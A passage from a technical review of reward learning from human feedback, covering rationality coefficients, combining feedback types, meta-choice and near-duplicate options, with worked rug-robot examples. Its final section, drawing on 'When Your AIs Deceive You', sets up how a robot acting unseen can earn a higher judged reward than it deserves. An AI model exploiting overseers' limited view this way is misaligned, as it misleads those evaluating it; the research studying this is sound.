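They tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions written to provoke biases. The smaller has 205 questions on eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger has about 29,000 test cases on 29 biases. The researchers generated the preferences themselves, usually marking the biased answer as preferred three times for every time they marked the correct one. They fitted a reward model to these labels, using the Mistral-7B language model, and then trained a second copy to score well on it. These are the shares of correct answers on the larger set, where the model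 scored 42.4% before any of this training:

| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed beta of 1 | Beta set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On the smaller set, the varying beta gave 49.2% and fixed values gave 9 to 10%. The varying beta's result was 8.3 points better than the untrained model's, but with only 21 test questions the improvement was not statistically significant. The larger experiment also worked with a second language model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 45.8% to 60.0%. The training did not significantly change Mistral's score on a general test of truthfulness.

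Fixed betas of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 all failed equally because of the scale ambiguity. A constant beta only rescales the fitted rewards, so the answer with more labels gets the higher reward at any value. If beta varies, the answer whose labels have the larger total beta gets the higher reward. With three biased labels for each correct one, the judge has to give the correct label more than three times the beta of a biased one. The beta it assigns must therefore depend on which answer the label favours, not just on the question. When the researchers lowered beta for questions likely to provoke a bias, regardless of which answer the label favoured, accuracy on the smaller set was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed beta.

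The results depend heavily on the judge. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four on which it was close to guessing. On the smaller dataset, the judge picked out the biased answer 98% of the time. A judge that accurate can nearly identify the right answers by itself, so some of the improvement probably comes from the judge rather than from the human preferences behind the labels. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ, and to correct the judge on types of bias where it tended to mistake the unbiased answer for the biased one. The method looks promising for questions that have a right answer, but the study used no real rater's preferences, and the method's value for matters of taste is unknown. They acknowledge the risk of paternalism when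 a language model decides which human preferences to discount.

A low beta also doesn't describe a biased person. At any beta above zero, the better of two answers is the more likely choice, but someone caught by a well-designed trick question usually picks the worse one, which requires a negative beta. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each rater a coefficient that can be positive or negative, so the learner can reverse the answers of someone who consistently picks the worse option instead of ignoring them. This makes the sign ambiguous as well as the scale, because flipping the signs of every rater's coefficient and the reward function leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The learner therefore needs another assumption, such as that most raters mean well.

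Other proposals assign beta differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the field, describes models with one beta per rater, but notes that a single number can't capture a rater whose reliability varies by context. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a separate beta for each feature in each question. A value of zero means the person did not attend to that feature, so their choice gives no information about its weight. The robot sets these values before it asks, so it must correctly predict which features the person will attend to.

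### When there is no known reward

Calibration requires someone to adopt a reward function that the researcher already knows. Ghosal and colleagues call this "incepting" a reward into a person's head and expect it to be difficult in some settings. People can easily adopt a reward defined by points on coloured tiles, but it is much harder to tell them how much to mind a scuffed rug, or exactly how much better one piece of advice is than another.

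The learner can instead estimate beta and the reward function together, but only relative betas come out of the data. If two people share a reward function and answer the same questions, their choices can show that one is three times as reliable as the other. They can't show whether the betas are 3 and 1 or 0.3 and 0.1. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, face this problem with raters of language models. They let reliability depend on a rater's characteristics x, such as age or education:

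$$\beta(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma \cdot \psi(x)$$

Here ψ₀ and ψ are known functions of the characteristics, unrelated to the grounding function. The learner estimates γ and the reward weights by improving each in turn while holding the other fixed. Without ψ₀, doubling γ and halving all the rewards would leave every prediction the same. Including ψ₀ prevents this, and under further assumptions Liu and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time with as few as 200 comparisons. However, the simulations used the correct ψ₀. The researcher has to choose this term, which fixes the scale as a known reward does in calibration, but has nothing to check the choice against.

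Even a well-calibrated beta may not transfer to what people want for themselves. A calibration game can measure how often someone confuses a 10-point path with a 7-point one, but not whether a clean rug is worth 3 or 30 of those points to them. Pressing the off switch is much stronger evidence if the rug is worth 30. People may also be more careful about their own floor than about coloured tiles in a game.

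A learner that cannot measure beta can instead assign probabilities to several values and average over them. In the rug example, if beta is equally likely to be 0.2, 1 or 5, the probability that the rug matters rises to 0.85 after a press of the off switch.

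## Combining kinds of feedback and learning from which kind a person used

Someone who lives with a robot may show it how to do a task, push its arm aside the next day and switch it off the day after that. To learn from all of these signals together, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities. For signals c₁ to c_n, the combined probability is

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i)))}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c)))}$$

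Each factor is the choice formula with that signal's own choice set, grounding function and rationality coefficient. The learner can combine any kinds of feedback, and their order doesn't affect the result.

Suppose the person in the rug example says they prefer the path around the rug to the path across it. Starting from even odds, this comparison makes the odds 3.5 to 1 that the rug matters, a probability of 0.78. The robot sets off across the rug anyway, and the person presses the off switch. Starting from even odds, the press alone would make the odds 15.4 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Together, the comparison and the press make the odds about 55 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

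Many systems instead add up one training loss for each kind of feedback, and their designers choose the weight of each loss. Baur and colleagues object that any such weighting is arbitrary, for example when there is one demonstration and 25 comparisons. In the product, the betas set the weights, so a wrong beta gives a signal the wrong weight.

The product is valid only if the signals are independent given the reward function, meaning that one signal would not help someone who already knew the reward function predict another. People can easily break this condition. If the learner asks the same comparison five times and the person repeats their first answer, the learner's probability rises to 0.998 when it should stay at 0.78. A person who wrongly believes the floor beside the rug is wet will make the same mistake in a demonstration, a comparison and a correction, and the learner will count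 it three times.

Several signals that agree can also leave the same question open. If the hypothesis that the trip is not worth making is included again, at equal prior odds, its probability after the comparison and the press is 0.57, and the probability that the rug matters is 0.42. The press alone gave almost the same figures, because the comparison doesn't distinguish between these two hypotheses. Adding a demonstration of going around raises the probability that the rug matters to 0.70.

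### The robot-arm example

Jeon and colleagues combined kinds of feedback in one example, using the robot arm whose hand-written reward function had left open some sets of weights that gave bad paths in new environments. They let beta go to infinity, which turns the product into an intersection, so a reward function remains possible only if it satisfies the inequalities from every signal.

To narrow down the candidate sets of weights, the robot showed an inefficient path that stayed too close to the table. Improving it to a more direct path ruled out some of the bad candidates. Finally, the robot asked which of two paths was better, and the answer favoured efficiency over distance to the table. Every remaining set of weights then gave the right path in both the training environments and the new ones.

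The researchers knew the true weights, derived the feedback from them and tried only one sequence of questions. The example shows that the three signals can complement each other, but it doesn't test how well the method works in general.

### Choosing what to ask for

A robot that can ask for feedback also has to decide which kind to ask for. Jeon and colleagues suggest the kind with the largest expected information gain. If b(r) is the learner's current probability for reward function r, the gain from kind i is

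$$I_i = \sum_r b(r) \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)\, \log \frac{P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', \mathcal{C}_i)\, b(r')}$$

For every answer the person might give, the learner divides the answer's probability under each reward function by its average probability under all of them. The information gain is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers and reward functions. It is zero if every reward function gives the answers the same probabilities, even if the answers are hard to predict.

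In the rug example with two hypotheses, the robot could set off across the rug and see whether the person presses the switch. This gives 0.41 bits of information, the same as asking the person to compare going across with going around, and slightly more than a demonstration.

Jeon and colleagues say that costs such as the person's time are easy to include, but they do not write out the rule. The simplest version chooses the kind with the largest value of

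$$I_i - \lambda k_i$$

where k_i is the cost of asking and λ converts costs into bits. The best kind depends on beta, but with three hypotheses and a beta of 1, a demonstration gave only 0.07 bits more than the best comparison. The robot should therefore ask for the comparison once the extra cost of a demonstration is worth more than that, so the costs will often decide the matter.

Information gain also leaves out what happens while the person is answering and whether the answer would change the robot's behaviour. A robot that tests the off switch by heading for the rug will cross it 27% of the time even if the rug matters, because the person doesn't always press the switch. This loss has to go into k_i. If the robot knows that the rug matters but is unsure whether crossing it is worth -1 or -5, asking the person to choose between crossing and standing still gives 0.13 bits. But the robot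 would go around in either case, so the question wastes the person's time.

### Demonstrations early, comparisons later

The 2020 grid experiment also included a learner that could choose between demonstrations and comparisons at each of its ten steps. Jeon and colleagues used four grids for asking questions and four for measuring regret. The mixed learner ended with lower regret than the one limited to demonstrations, and it reached that level in fewer steps than the one limited to comparisons. Demonstrations were the better choice early and comparisons later. Ibarz and colleagues had set the same order by hand for Atari games in 2018, and Palan and colleagues had done so for motion planning in 2019.

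This is weaker support for the information-gain rule than it seems, because the experiment didn't use that rule. Since the answers were free of errors, the learner picked the question that would leave the fewest reward functions. It scored a demonstration by the average number of reward functions left, but a comparison by the number left after the less helpful answer. Suppose a comparison would leave 80 of 100 equally likely reward functions after one answer and 20 after the other. The learner scored it as leaving 80, although the average is 68. This scoring favours demonstrations, so it may partly explain the early preference for them.

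The order is still reasonable to expect because many reward functions share the same best path. Even a perfect demonstration can't distinguish between those functions, but a comparison between two bad paths sometimes can. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, which studies how a teacher should choose feedback, supports this. In one small grid with five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the least ambiguity. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left less ambiguity than demonstrations, and the paper proves that this holds whenever the person's ranking of worse paths gives information that the best paths don't.

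### Choosing where to ask

That paper also shows that the choice of environment can matter more than the choice of feedback. A learner that collects feedback only where there is no rug will never find out whether the rug matters, like the designer who tested the rug robot in a bare room. For linear reward functions, the paper proves that ambiguity about the reward remains after unlimited feedback in one environment if another environment contains paths whose features differ in a way that no two paths in the first do.

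Its algorithm first lists every inequality that any feedback in any training environment could produce. It then repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most new inequalities, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. Finally, it picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

The tests used 50 grids of 6 by 6 squares and 50 small lava worlds, with 10 of each held out. Regret was the loss relative to the best behaviour under the true reward function, averaged over ten runs. When the algorithm chose the questions, regret for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops was zero on the held-out grids and close to zero in the lava worlds. Choosing the same number of questions at random left some regret in every case. The algorithm also needed fewer environments, for example 5.5 instead of 7.1 to teach the lava worlds by demonstration,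 and 12.0 instead of 15.0 to teach them by stops.

The paper uses reward-rational choice only in the limit of infinite beta and has no human participants. The teaching program knew the true reward function, so it could choose feedback that a learner would not know to ask for. Random selection is also a weak baseline. The results therefore show how much a learner can gain from well-chosen feedback, but the paper leaves noisy human feedback to future work.

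### The kind of feedback as a choice

The product formula suits a robot that decides which kind of feedback the person gives. If the person chooses the kind, that choice is also evidence. For example, someone who switches a robot off when they could have pushed it onto a better path shows that they didn't think the push was worth making. Jeon and colleagues call this meta-choice and model it by applying the choice formula twice, once to the kind of feedback and once to the option within that kind.

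The learner begins with the second choice, because the value of a kind depends on what the person would do with it. For each kind, it computes the average reward of the behaviour that would result:

$$V_i(r) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)\, r(\psi_i(c))$$

The person then chooses a kind according to these values, with a rationality coefficient β₀ for how reliably they pick the better kind:

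$$P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta_0 V_i(r))}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_0 V_j(r))}$$

The probability of the feedback is the product of the two, added up over the kinds:

$$P(c \mid r) = \sum_i P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)\, P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r)$$

The sum is needed because an option can belong to more than one kind of feedback. If a person leaves the robot alone, the learner can't tell whether they were considering pressing the switch or correcting the path.

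Suppose the robot in the rug example heads across the rug, and all the coefficients are 1. The person can use either the switch or a correction. With the switch, they can press it or leave it alone. With a correction, they can redirect the robot around the rug or leave the robot alone.

| | Rug does not matter | Rug matters |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward if the person uses the switch | 2.86 | -0.27 |
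| Average reward if the person uses a correction | 2.73 | 1.86 |
| Chance of choosing the switch | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Chance of pressing it, having chosen it | 0.047 | 0.731 |
| Chance of a press overall | 0.025 | 0.078 |

After a press, the probability that the rug matters is 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.025), or about 0.76, compared with 0.94 when the switch was the only option. Someone who minds the rug still wants the robot to reach the goal, so they would choose a correction 89% of the time, which makes a press weaker evidence that the rug matters.

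The inferences from other feedback change as well. If the person redirects the robot around the rug, the probability is 0.87 instead of 0.78. If they do nothing, it falls to 0.08, compared with 0.22 when they had only the switch, because they had a good way to object and didn't use it. A press is now also stronger evidence that the trip is not worth making. If that hypothesis is included at equal prior odds, its probability after a press is 0.88 instead of 0.56.

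A single choice set with all three options also gave 0.76 after a press. Using two stages, however, lets the learner treat someone who picks the wrong kind of feedback differently from someone who picks the right kind but carries it out badly, as people do when they push a heavy arm.

Jeon and colleagues note that the person may weigh the robot's reward against their own effort, though the paper's formula leaves this out. If the effort of correcting the robot lowers the person's reward by 2 units, a press gives 0.89, because the person may have pressed the switch only to avoid that work. The model also assumes that the person knows which signals the robot can interpret. It doesn't apply to evidence people leave unintentionally, such as a clean rug.

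### The lava test

Jeon and colleagues tested meta-choice in a simulated grid with a goal and some lava, where the person could press an off switch or correct the robot's path. In one layout, every available correction went through lava, so the switch was the better choice, while in the other a correction was better. They compared a learner that also learned from which kind of feedback the person chose with one that learned only from the feedback itself.

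The learner with meta-choice ruled out more reward functions in both layouts. In the layout where the person pressed the switch, the learner became more confident that lava is bad, since the person had rejected every path through it. In the layout where the person corrected the robot, the learner found out more about the value of the goal, because the person could have stopped the robot and chose not to. The learner with meta-choice also had lower regret on grids it had not seen, and its advantage grew with β₀. When β₀ is zero, the person chooses the kind of feedback at random, and the two learners did equally well.

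The simulated person followed the two-stage formula exactly, and the learner knew the person's β₀. The results show that a learner can get information from which kind of feedback a person chose if the model is right, but they don't show whether people choose between kinds of feedback in this way.

### When the person makes no such choice

People may press the off switch simply because it is closest, or because they have forgotten that the robot accepts corrections. The right β₀ for them is zero, and the probability that the rug matters should stay at 0.94 after a press. If the robot assumes a β₀ of 2, the probability falls to 0.28, and if it assumes 3, to 0.04. The robot then decides to cross the rug, which the person has just stopped it from doing.

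This happens because the press is a poor choice under both hypotheses, and at a high β₀ it is much poorer if the rug matters. If the learner also considers the hypothesis that the trip is not worth making, it has a better explanation for the press and doesn't conclude that it should cross. The example is extreme, but a real learner will often lack the hypothesis it needs.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar problem in simulation. They varied the person's true β₀, let the learner assume values from 0 to 10, and averaged the results over 50 random reward functions. When the person chose the kind of feedback at random, a learner that assumed meta-choice ended up with badly wrong beliefs and high regret. When the person's true β₀ was 2.5, 5 or 7.5, a wrong assumption about β₀ changed the learner's beliefs very little.

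The correct β₀ did not always give the lowest regret. The researchers attribute this to the true β₀ also setting how often each kind of feedback occurs. Their measure of regret may also contribute. They averaged regret over the posterior, as if the robot picked one reward function at random and acted on it, and such a robot can benefit from being overconfident.

"Reward-rational implicit choice" recommends dropping meta-choice for people who are poor at choosing between kinds of feedback. A robot doesn't know at first how well a person chooses, so assuming β₀ is zero seems the safer default. The robot could raise β₀ after seeing the person switch sensibly between kinds on a task whose reward function it knows.

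### Training on six kinds of feedback

Neither of the larger recent systems that learn from many kinds of feedback uses meta-choice. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (the average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions) and comparisons between descriptions. They tested these six kinds in ten simulated environments, six with walking, running or swimming bodies, one with a robot arm and three with driving tasks. For each kind, they generated 10,000 pieces of feedback by computer, mostly about segments of 50 steps, and trained a separate neural network to predict reward. They then trained agents on each network's predicted rewards.

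They describe all six kinds with choice sets and grounding functions, but only some of the training follows this model. Comparisons, corrections and comparisons between descriptions use the Bradley-Terry formula. Demonstrations use it too, with random behaviour as the only alternative. For ratings and descriptions, the network learns to predict the number directly, since a rating does not fit the choice model well.

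Agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched the expert agents in three environments but did much worse in others, such as those with a swimming or four-legged body. Comparisons, the standard choice for language models, were no better than other kinds and often worse. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions usually did best and also held up better when the researchers added noise.

The result for descriptions may not carry over to people. The program labelled every cluster with its true average reward, and few people could put accurate numbers on 10,000 clusters of joint angles and forces. Equal numbers of feedback items also don't necessarily take equal effort. The similarity of a learned reward function to the true one was a poor guide to how well an agent would do. Learned rewards for the four-legged body correlated highly with the true ones, but the agents did badly, while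 agents for a humanoid body came close to the expert with much lower correlations.

Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of the six networks. One version gave less weight to less certain predictions. The average matched the best single kind for a running cheetah, but for a two-legged walker it was no better than a typical single kind.

Averaging beliefs loses information that multiplying likelihoods keeps. In the rug example, averaging the beliefs from the comparison and the press gives a 0.86 probability that the rug matters, lower than the 0.94 from the press alone, while multiplying the likelihoods gives 0.98. Separately trained networks also output rewards in different units, so a network with larger outputs can dominate an unweighted average.

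### One posterior from four kinds

Baur and colleagues come closer to the product formula. They learn one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops by multiplying a likelihood for each kind. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, and demonstrations follow the version of the choice model that scores actions by their Q-values. Ratings and stops don't follow the choice model. A rating depends on where a trajectory's reward, plus noise, falls among a series of thresholds, and a stop depends on accumulated regret.

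Computing the exact posterior takes too much computation for large problems, so the researchers train a network to approximate it. For every state and action, the network outputs a normal distribution over the reward. Training draws rewards from these distributions, computes the probability of each piece of feedback given those rewards, and adjusts the network to raise that probability, with a penalty for moving too far from the prior. A second network estimates the Q-values needed for demonstrations and stops, and another penalty keeps the two networks consistent. The researchers don't have to weight the kinds of feedback against each other, but they must tune the two penalties.

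The approximation uses a separate bell curve for each state and action, so it cannot represent a belief that either the rug matters or the trip is not worth making, but not both.

On three small grids, the method performed about as well as a standard method for sampling from the posterior, and took about 5 seconds instead of about 155. Baur and colleagues also ran two experiments comparing learning from one kind of feedback with learning from all four. In the first, the amount of each kind was fixed, and on the grids it was 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. In the second, the total amount of feedback was the same however many kinds the learner used. The scores below are averages over ten runs, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for an agent trained on the true reward function.

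| Environment | Best single kind, fixed amounts | All four, fixed amounts | Best single kind, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with rare reward | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
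| Lunar Lander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

With a fixed amount of each kind, combining all four scored highest on every grid, but the combination contained far more feedback than any one kind. When the total amount of feedback was equal, the advantage disappeared on the cliff grid and reversed on the other two. Some pairs still did well, such as demonstrations with ratings, which scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the grid with rare reward, well above any single kind. This suggests that a learner benefits more from two kinds that cover each other's gaps than from every kind available. The standard errors on the grids are often around 10 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

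The evidence for multiplying over averaging is stronger. When Baur and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of feedback separately and averaged the results, the agents scored 54.9 on the cliff grid, 47.3 on the trap grid and 59.9 on Lunar Lander. With one joint posterior, the agents scored 100.0, 95.3 and 93.5.

They also tested learners with wrong assumptions about the simulated person. When comparisons, ratings or stops were noisier or less frequent than assumed, a learner with all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its score on the cliff and rare-reward grids, while learners with only the affected kind often lost most of theirs. Demonstrations were the exception. When the learner assumed a beta of 10 for a demonstrator whose true beta was 0.1, its score on the cliff grid fell from 100 to 38, even though only one of the 385 pieces of feedback was a demonstration.

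The rug example shows how a single signal can mislead the learner so badly. If the learner assumes a beta of 10 for one demonstration of crossing the rug, it would take 24 comparisons in favour of going around, at a beta of 1, to cancel it. Multiplying likelihoods protects the learner from a bad signal only if the learner does not greatly overrate the signal's reliability.

### Evidence from people

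Both projects used only simulated feedback, and both groups name real human feedback as the next step. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, had already built an interface for collecting ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions from people. They expected the quality of each kind of feedback to vary with the task, the stage of training and the person's knowledge and effort. A single beta for each kind would miss this variation.

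They found few earlier studies with people. In one, Koert and colleagues had 20 participants teach a robot through several input channels in a simulated kitchen and a sorting task. The feedback improved the robot's performance, but some channels were not intuitive, and people could become frustrated if the robot ignored their input. In the other, with 27 participants, Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain was a good way to choose a robot's questions. That study was about how to formulate questions, so it doesn't settle whether information gain is also a good way to choose between kinds of feedback.

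## Whether people choose as the model says

In most of the experiments so far, a program stood in for the person and chose by the same formula that the learner assumed. Those results carry over to people only if people choose roughly by that formula. The formula predicts how a third option affects a person's choice between the first two, and this prediction is unusually easy to check.

### What singles out the exponential

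Economists call Luce's choice axiom independence of irrelevant alternatives, because it keeps the odds between two options the same whatever else is on offer. Pitis proves that a version of it forces the choice formula to be exponential. In that version, the odds of picking one option over another depend only on the difference d between their values, through a function h(d) that is the same for every pair and rises with d. With three options a, b and c, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so

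$$h(d_1)\, h(d_2) = h(d_1 + d_2).$$

The only increasing functions with this property are the exponentials, h(d) = exp(βd). For example, if the rug does not matter and β is 1, the odds of choosing across over around are 2.7 and the odds of choosing around over still are 7.4. The odds of choosing across over still must then be their product, 20.1.

The argument depends on there being a third option. If people only ever choose between two, any rising curve fits the condition, so the condition gives no reason to prefer the exponential for the pairwise comparisons used to train language models.

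A further condition ties how often someone picks an option to how much they would lose without it. It leads to the soft value that appeared earlier in the scoring of single actions, and to the rule

$$P(a) = 1 - \exp\left(-\beta\,[V(\mathcal{C}) - V(\mathcal{C} \setminus a)]\right),$$

where V is the value of having a set of options to choose from. If the rug does not matter, having all three trajectories is worth 3.35, and losing the way across lowers that to 2.13, which gives the familiar 0.705 for crossing. Pitis concedes that this second condition is a strong assumption and does much of the work in the proof.

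The theorem prescribes how an artificial agent should randomise, whereas Luce wanted to describe people. It isn't evidence that people choose this way, but it does suggest testing whether adding or removing other options changes the odds between two fixed ones.

### Near-duplicate options

The formula also follows from a model in which a person misjudges the value of each option by a random amount and picks whichever seems best. As Pitis recounts, John Yellott showed in 1977 that if the errors are independent and there are at least three options, the axiom holds only when the errors follow the Gumbel distribution. Independent errors are plausible for a choice between an apple and a bus ticket, but much less so for two paths around a rug that differ by a centimetre, since anyone who overrates one will overrate the other.

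In the rug example, suppose the learner lists ten nearly identical paths around the rug instead of one, or ten across it instead of one. In either case, the person goes around.

| Learner's choice set | Chance of going around if the rug does not matter | Chance if it matters | Probability that the rug matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path of each kind | 0.259 | 0.844 | 0.76 |
| Ten paths around | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.56 |
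| Ten paths across | 0.035 | 0.612 | 0.95 |

The person and the room are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how finely the learner divides the space, and it is hard to say what the right division would be for a robot that can move continuously.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people follow the Boltzmann model when several options are alike. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. The first group, of 40, chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and an equally long one to the right, and 47.5% went left. The second group, of 37, had two more paths on the right, with the same length, colour and number of turns as the original one there. From the first group's choices, the model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. A learner that assumed the model was correct, with beta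 at 1, would infer from the second group's choices that the left path was worth about 0.7 more than the average path on the right, although the first group slightly preferred the right.

Their repair divides each trajectory's weight by the number of trajectories like it:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

The similarity s is largest when two trajectories have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features become less alike. An automatic procedure sets the width of the curve from a sample of trajectories. With this measure, ten identical paths around the rug count for a tenth each, and the learner's answer returns to 0.76. In the experiment, the corrected model predicted that 47.5% would still go left.

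The result is less secure than it looks. Bobu and colleagues found that the 41% differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from their own model's (p = 0.4). But 41% is only 15 of 37 people, and the test treated the first group's 47.5% as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in that figure would make the evidence against the Boltzmann model borderline. Their model's prediction also depends on which features it uses. The researchers assigned a density of one to the left path and three to each path on the right. If path length and contact with the obstacle had been the only features, all four paths would have counted as duplicates, and the prediction for the left would have been a quarter.

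Economists have an older remedy, the nested logit model, in which the modeller sorts the options into groups. The weight of group k is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\mu}{\beta_k} \log \sum_{c \in k} \exp(\beta_k\, r(c))\right),$$

where β_k is the rationality coefficient for choices inside the group and μ is the one for choices between groups. If the two are equal, this is the ordinary formula. With μ at 1 and β_k at 10, ten paths around the rug give 0.74 instead of 0.56. Somebody still has to decide which options belong together.

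### The same condition in language models

Near-duplicates are common in text. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase each other. The formula gives the ten paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the distinct reply 9%.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, showed how this can make a learned reward function rank replies wrongly. They used replies from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which was more informative. When each query paired one reply from each model and a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's, standard reward learning correctly scored GPT-4's replies higher. When each query had one reply from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the same procedure could score GPT-3.5's replies higher on new data, even though a large majority still preferred GPT-4's.

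The reversal is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer the concise style, while the others prefer the informative style and pick at random among the k informative replies. A learner that fits the choice formula will find that

$$r_{\text{concise}} - r_{\text{informative}} = \log \frac{k\,p}{1 - p}.$$

If 30% prefer the concise style, the difference is -0.85 with one informative reply and +0.25 with three. The sign becomes positive when p, the share who prefer the concise style, exceeds 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of informative replies. The formula fails because it treats all the variation as noise around a single reward function, although each annotator chooses perfectly by their own taste.

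Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual pipeline, which compares two replies at a time, but that small changes to the query format or the learning algorithm can expose it. In 2026, Pitis still knew of no work that trained language models on preferences with nested groups.

### Habits and other consistent errors

A person who walks to work by route A four days running, though route B is better, will probably take route A on the fifth. The choice formula predicts route B with high confidence every morning, because it treats each day's error as a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use this example to argue that people's errors are consistent over time. They propose that people choose a policy instead of a trajectory:

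$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

Here J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. The model starts with these probabilities and updates them from the person's behavior, so their past actions help predict their next ones.

Habits mislead a learner in the same way as repeated answers to the same comparison, because the learner counts one choice many times. If it treats five habitual trips around the rug as separate choices, it assigns a probability of 0.997 that the rug matters, when the probability should stay at 0.76.

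Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy model on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup, using other researchers' recordings of people playing together. The models had to predict each player's next action from everything they had done so far. In all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing. The policy model predicted nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which imitates people after training on many recordings, though it learned only from the few minutes of the game in progress. Robots trained with the policy model as a partner also cooperated better with a simulated human than robots trained with the Boltzmann model.

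The headline comparison exaggerates how badly the Boltzmann model does, for two reasons. First, most of the players' actions were "stay", which does nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan remove these actions in an appendix, the Boltzmann model predicts better, though still worse than the other two. Second, they set beta to 10, the lowest value at which the simulated cooks still earned a worthwhile reward, instead of fitting it to the players. At a beta of zero the Boltzmann model is random guessing, so a fitted value could hardly have done worse than random. Still, the players were predictable in ways that the model misses.

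Laidlaw and Dragan warn that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, inferring the correct reward from behaviour alone will be impossible. That seems too strong. Bayes' rule compares reward functions with each other, so a model that gives a person's actions a tiny probability can still lead to the right reward function if those actions are even less likely under the wrong ones.

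They expect their model to improve reward learning but leave testing this to future work. It would not help much with the rug, because their formula scores a policy by the total reward of all its trips, and the habit of always going around loses a lot of reward for someone who does not mind the rug. With beta at 1 and only three fixed habits to choose from, five trips around the rug still bring the probability that it matters up to 0.99.

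### Acting and teaching

People may behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Someone walking to the door would pass close to the edge of the rug, but might leave an obvious gap if they were teaching a robot to keep off it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) calls people literal if they just pursue the objective, and pedagogic if they choose whatever best teaches the objective to a robot that assumes they are literal. The robot can assume a person is either kind, and the paper examines which wrong assumption is worse.

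The robot and the person want the same thing, so the paper treats them as players in a game with one shared payoff U. The pedagogic person, by definition, responds as well as possible to the literal robot. The literal robot responds as well as possible to the literal person. Together these give

$$U(\text{pedagogic person, literal robot}) \ge U(\text{literal person, literal robot}) \ge U(\text{literal person, pedagogic robot}).$$

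A robot that takes people literally can therefore only gain if they are in fact teaching it, but a robot that assumes they are teaching can lose if they aren't, for example by treating the width of a gap that someone left without thinking as a deliberate signal. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the paper's experiments agreed with the theorem.

This makes the literal reading safer, but not always better. If the person really is pedagogic in the model's sense, a robot that accounts for this does at least as well as a literal one. But people who are trying to teach may not do it as the model expects. The mushroom guides, for example, preferred true descriptions to more profitable exaggerations.

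### People who see only part of what happened

The formula also assumes that the person knows what each option led to. *When Your AIs Deceive You* drops this assumption. The person sees an observation o of each trajectory and judges it by what probably happened:

$$P(o_1) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim B(o_1)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim B(o_1)}[r(\xi)]\right) + \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim B(o_2)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

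B(o) is the person's belief about the trajectory after seeing o. The choice is still reward-rational, with this belief as the grounding function. The errors occur because the learner grounds the choice in the real trajectory instead.

Suppose the rug matters and the person is in the next room. If the robot arrives unseen, the person thinks it is equally likely to have crossed the rug or gone around it. The robot can also take a longer route around the rug, past the open door, and that route is worth 1.

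| What the robot does | True reward | Reward as the person judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the rug in view | -1 | -1 |
| Crosses the rug unseen | -1 | 0.5 |
| Goes around unseen | 2 | 0.5 |
| Goes around past the open door | 1 | 1 |

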